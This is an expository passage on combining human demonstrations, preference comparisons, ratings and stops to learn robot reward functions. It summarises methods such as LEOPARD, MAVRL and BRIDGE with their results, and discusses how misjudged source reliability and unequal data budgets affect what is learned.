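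Merker and colleagues simulated the coffee task and a second task in which the arm carries a utensil past a stove, a person and an overhead rack. The simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features. Compared with a learner that relied equally on the demonstrations for every feature, the new method achieved 13.0% more reward after five questions and 11.3% more after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of task and neglected features. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove task.

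The method depends on sorting the features correctly. If the software wrongly marks a feature as neglected, the learner discards good information and needs extra questions to recover it. The software can also miss a neglected feature. It looks for features that vary from one demonstration to the next, but the awkward joystick makes every demonstration equally high. The software would probably treat the height as well taught, and the learner would keep the wrong weight.

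Twelve people then tested the method by answering questions about the coffee task. The researchers told them what the robot should learn, showed them three good trajectories, and gave the software the correct list of neglected features. Discarding the misleading weights and explaining the questions each significantly improved the learned reward, and each helped more when used with the other. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload.

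However, people didn't significantly prefer the versions with explanations, and one participant liked being able to balance the different goals. The simulations suggest that this balance matters for learning too. When the person had neglected only one feature, explanations helped for the first few questions, but the learned reward then got worse. Someone who thinks only about the laptop shows that they care about it, but not how much tilt they would accept to stay farther from it. A designer could therefore ask focused questions first and then let people consider all the features.

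Merker and colleagues also compared the effort of answering questions with that of an earlier group, who had given new demonstrations by guiding the arm by hand after similar explanations. On a standard workload questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, physical demand averaged 3.8 for the questions and 31.7 for the demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for the questions and 24.2 for the demonstrations, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. These were separate groups of 12 people, so differences between the groups may account for part of the large gap in physical demand.

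### Learning from everything at once

The shared choice model of Jeon and colleagues lets a learner combine sources in any order, without finishing with one before starting on another. They illustrate the benefit with a small grid world in which a robot has to reach a goal near a rug, and the learner must infer how much the person cares about avoiding the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. If a comparison shows two paths that both end at the goal, the learner can infer something about the rug from the answer, but nothing about the goal. A demonstration also lets the learner rule out reward functions that make the goal undesirable, because the person could have gone elsewhere and didn't.

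The difficulty is that a demonstration is a choice among every trajectory the person could have produced, and for most real tasks no computer can list them all. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) avoid this in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*. Their method, LEOPARD, compares each demonstration only with attempts the policy has actually made:

P(demonstration ranks first) = exp(β · R(demonstration)) / [exp(β · R(demonstration)) + Σ exp(β · R(attempt))], with the sum running over the policy's attempts.

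LEOPARD fits one reward model to these rankings and to people's comparisons, trains the policy, collects new comparisons and repeats. It can also use examples of bad behaviour, which it ranks below the policy's attempts.

Brown and colleagues compared LEOPARD with the usual sequence, in which a reward model learns from demonstrations and then from preferences. In four simulated tasks, with two or four demonstrations and 64 to 512 preference comparisons, LEOPARD did considerably better every time. They suggest that the usual sequence can lose information from the demonstrations during the second stage, while LEOPARD keeps using it. But LEOPARD also used a ranking of the demonstrations, which the usual sequence couldn't use, so the results don't isolate the effect of learning from both sources together.

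The ranking rule also has a weakness, because it places the demonstrations above everything the policy does, including later attempts that may be better. If people demonstrate aggressive driving but prefer to be driven gently, the rule ranks every gentle drive by the policy below their demonstrations, and their comparisons have to outweigh that ranking.

MAVRL, Baur and colleagues' method, has no such rule. A network estimates the reward for each action and how uncertain that estimate is. Each kind of feedback has its own probability formula, and the network is trained to find rewards that make all the feedback probable at once. The table shows scores for policies learned from simulated feedback, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is roughly the best result from training on the true reward.

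| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with few rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot (a swinging arm) | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
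| Lunar lander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

In the grids, learning from all the sources together did better than using any single source or averaging separate reward models, as Metz and colleagues had done earlier. Averaging scored 54.9 in the grid with a cliff and 47.3 in the grid with a trap. One problem with averaging is that separate models may use different scales. If one scores behaviour from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 100, the second largely determines the average, however bad its data were.

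### How a bad source can outweigh a good one

Learning from all the sources at once removes the need to choose a weight for each, but only if their reliability is known. The rationality coefficient β, which describes a person's mistakes, then also determines how many good answers to preference queries it takes to outweigh a bad demonstration.

Suppose the learner has seen three demonstrations with the awkward joystick, all wide and high, and then asks about the height. The person's answers are 90% reliable, and each one says "low". How many it takes to make "wide and low" more probable than "wide and high" depends on how reliable the learner thinks the demonstrations are:

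| Assumed reliability of a demonstration | Odds in favour of "wide and high" after three demonstrations | Answers needed to reverse them |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2 to 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 343 to 1 | 3 |
| 97% | About 900,000 to 1 | 7 |

The people and the data are the same in every row. A learner that stops after five questions will get the height right in the first two cases and wrong in the third.

Baur and colleagues tested a more extreme version of this mistake by simulating an almost random demonstrator (β = 0.1) while the learner assumed β = 10. The score with all four sources fell from 100 to 38 in the grid with a cliff and from 100 to 50 in the grid with few rewards. Each grid had only one demonstration, alongside 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. When they made the comparisons almost random instead, the scores fell only to about 90.

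One demonstration can do so much damage because the learner treats every step as a separate choice. At β = 10, a single step 1 point worse than the alternative counts as much as four or five answers that are 90% reliable, and a nearly random demonstrator takes many bad steps. Each score averages ten runs that varied widely, so the exact values are uncertain, but both grids show the same pattern.

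Ghosal and colleagues' advice to measure β or guess low therefore matters even more when a designer combines sources. But guessing low for every source isn't enough, because the balance between them depends on their relative β values. If β is ten times too low for answers but correct for demonstrations, the demonstrations will have too much influence.

When sources disagree, something is wrong, but the designer can't tell from the disagreement alone which source is at fault. The designer can find out by giving people a known goal, such as carrying the cup low, and asking them to demonstrate it and answer questions about it. If they still carry the cup too high in the demonstrations, the joystick is the likely cause. The test takes a few minutes per person and also lets the designer estimate a separate β for each source.

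### Refining a cloned policy

The methods so far use demonstrations to learn a reward function. A designer can instead train a policy to imitate the demonstrations and then use preferences to improve it, much as developers of language models do. This avoids the dangerous early attempts of an untrained robot.

Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025) analyse this approach in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, BRIDGE, has three steps:

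1. It clones the demonstrations and estimates how the environment responds to actions.
2. It draws a boundary around the clone that should contain the expert's true policy with high probability. With n demonstrations, the distance from the clone to the boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
3. It asks people to compare the behaviour of policies inside the boundary and gradually rules out the worse ones.

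They measure the result by regret, the total amount by which the policies shown to people fall short of the best one. Leaving out constants and some slowly growing terms, the regret after T questions is at most

√T · √log(1 + T/n) + √T / √(n · γ)

where γ is the lowest probability with which the expert reaches any situation and takes a given action there, among those that occur at all. For 100 questions, going from 10 demonstrations to 1,000 reduces the first term from 15.5 to 3.1 and the second to a tenth of its size. With enough demonstrations, the regret approaches zero, because the boundary leaves almost nothing but the expert's own policy.

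This guarantee assumes that the expert's behaviour is already the best possible by the standards people use in their answers. If it isn't, more demonstrations can make the result worse. Suppose the policy that people would like most is 0.2 away from their demonstrated driving. With 100 demonstrations, the boundary might be at 0.5, so their answers can lead the learner to that policy. With 10,000 demonstrations, the boundary moves in to 0.05, and the learner can't reach that policy, whatever people answer.

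In four simulated tasks, BRIDGE had lower regret than either cloning or preference learning alone. Macuglia and colleagues also confirmed that the demonstrations did little to narrow the search if the allowed region was too large, and that the region could exclude the best policy if it was too small. A designer who suspects that people don't want a copy of their own behaviour should therefore set a wider boundary than the formula suggests, and use separate limits to keep the robot from doing anything dangerous.

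### When one source is better

Adding a source can make the result worse even when its data aren't corrupted. In Baur and colleagues' lunar lander task, demonstrations alone scored 115.7, while all four sources together scored 93.5. LEOPARD also did best with demonstrations alone in two of its four tasks, the lunar lander and a four-legged body. These demonstrations came from policies trained on the true reward, so the other sources had little to add. A company whose operators already perform a task almost perfectly may also gain little from other sources.

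A fair test also has to keep the total amount of data the same. In the table above, the learner with all four sources had more data than any single-source learner because it received the data from all four. Baur and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fixed total of 64 pieces of feedback for most tasks and 256 for the lunar lander. Using all four sources then no longer clearly beat the best single source in any task. In the grid with a trap, the four sources together scored 46.3, while comparisons alone scored 74.5.

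Using two sources sometimes worked much better than using all four. The best pair also outscored the best single source in the grid with a cliff, 99.1 to 61.6. However, the test counted a demonstration and a rating as one piece of feedback each, so a designer should repeat the comparison with equal amounts of people's time.

A second source adds little if it has the same fault as the first. A user who can't see that an installation failed will overlook the failure both when demonstrating and when comparing two logs. The sources then seem to confirm each other, and the learner becomes more confident in the mistake. Testing whether the program runs would be more useful than either source.

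A designer can test whether a second source helps by training one learner with it and one without it, then comparing their predictions on data that neither has seen. The test data should come from the most trustworthy source available, such as careful comparisons by people who had plenty of time. If the test data were instead demonstrations given with an awkward joystick, a learner that copied the errors caused by the joystick would appear better. The test also needs enough data. With 100 test answers, the difference between a learner that predicts 80% correctly and one that predicts 75% could easily be due to chance.
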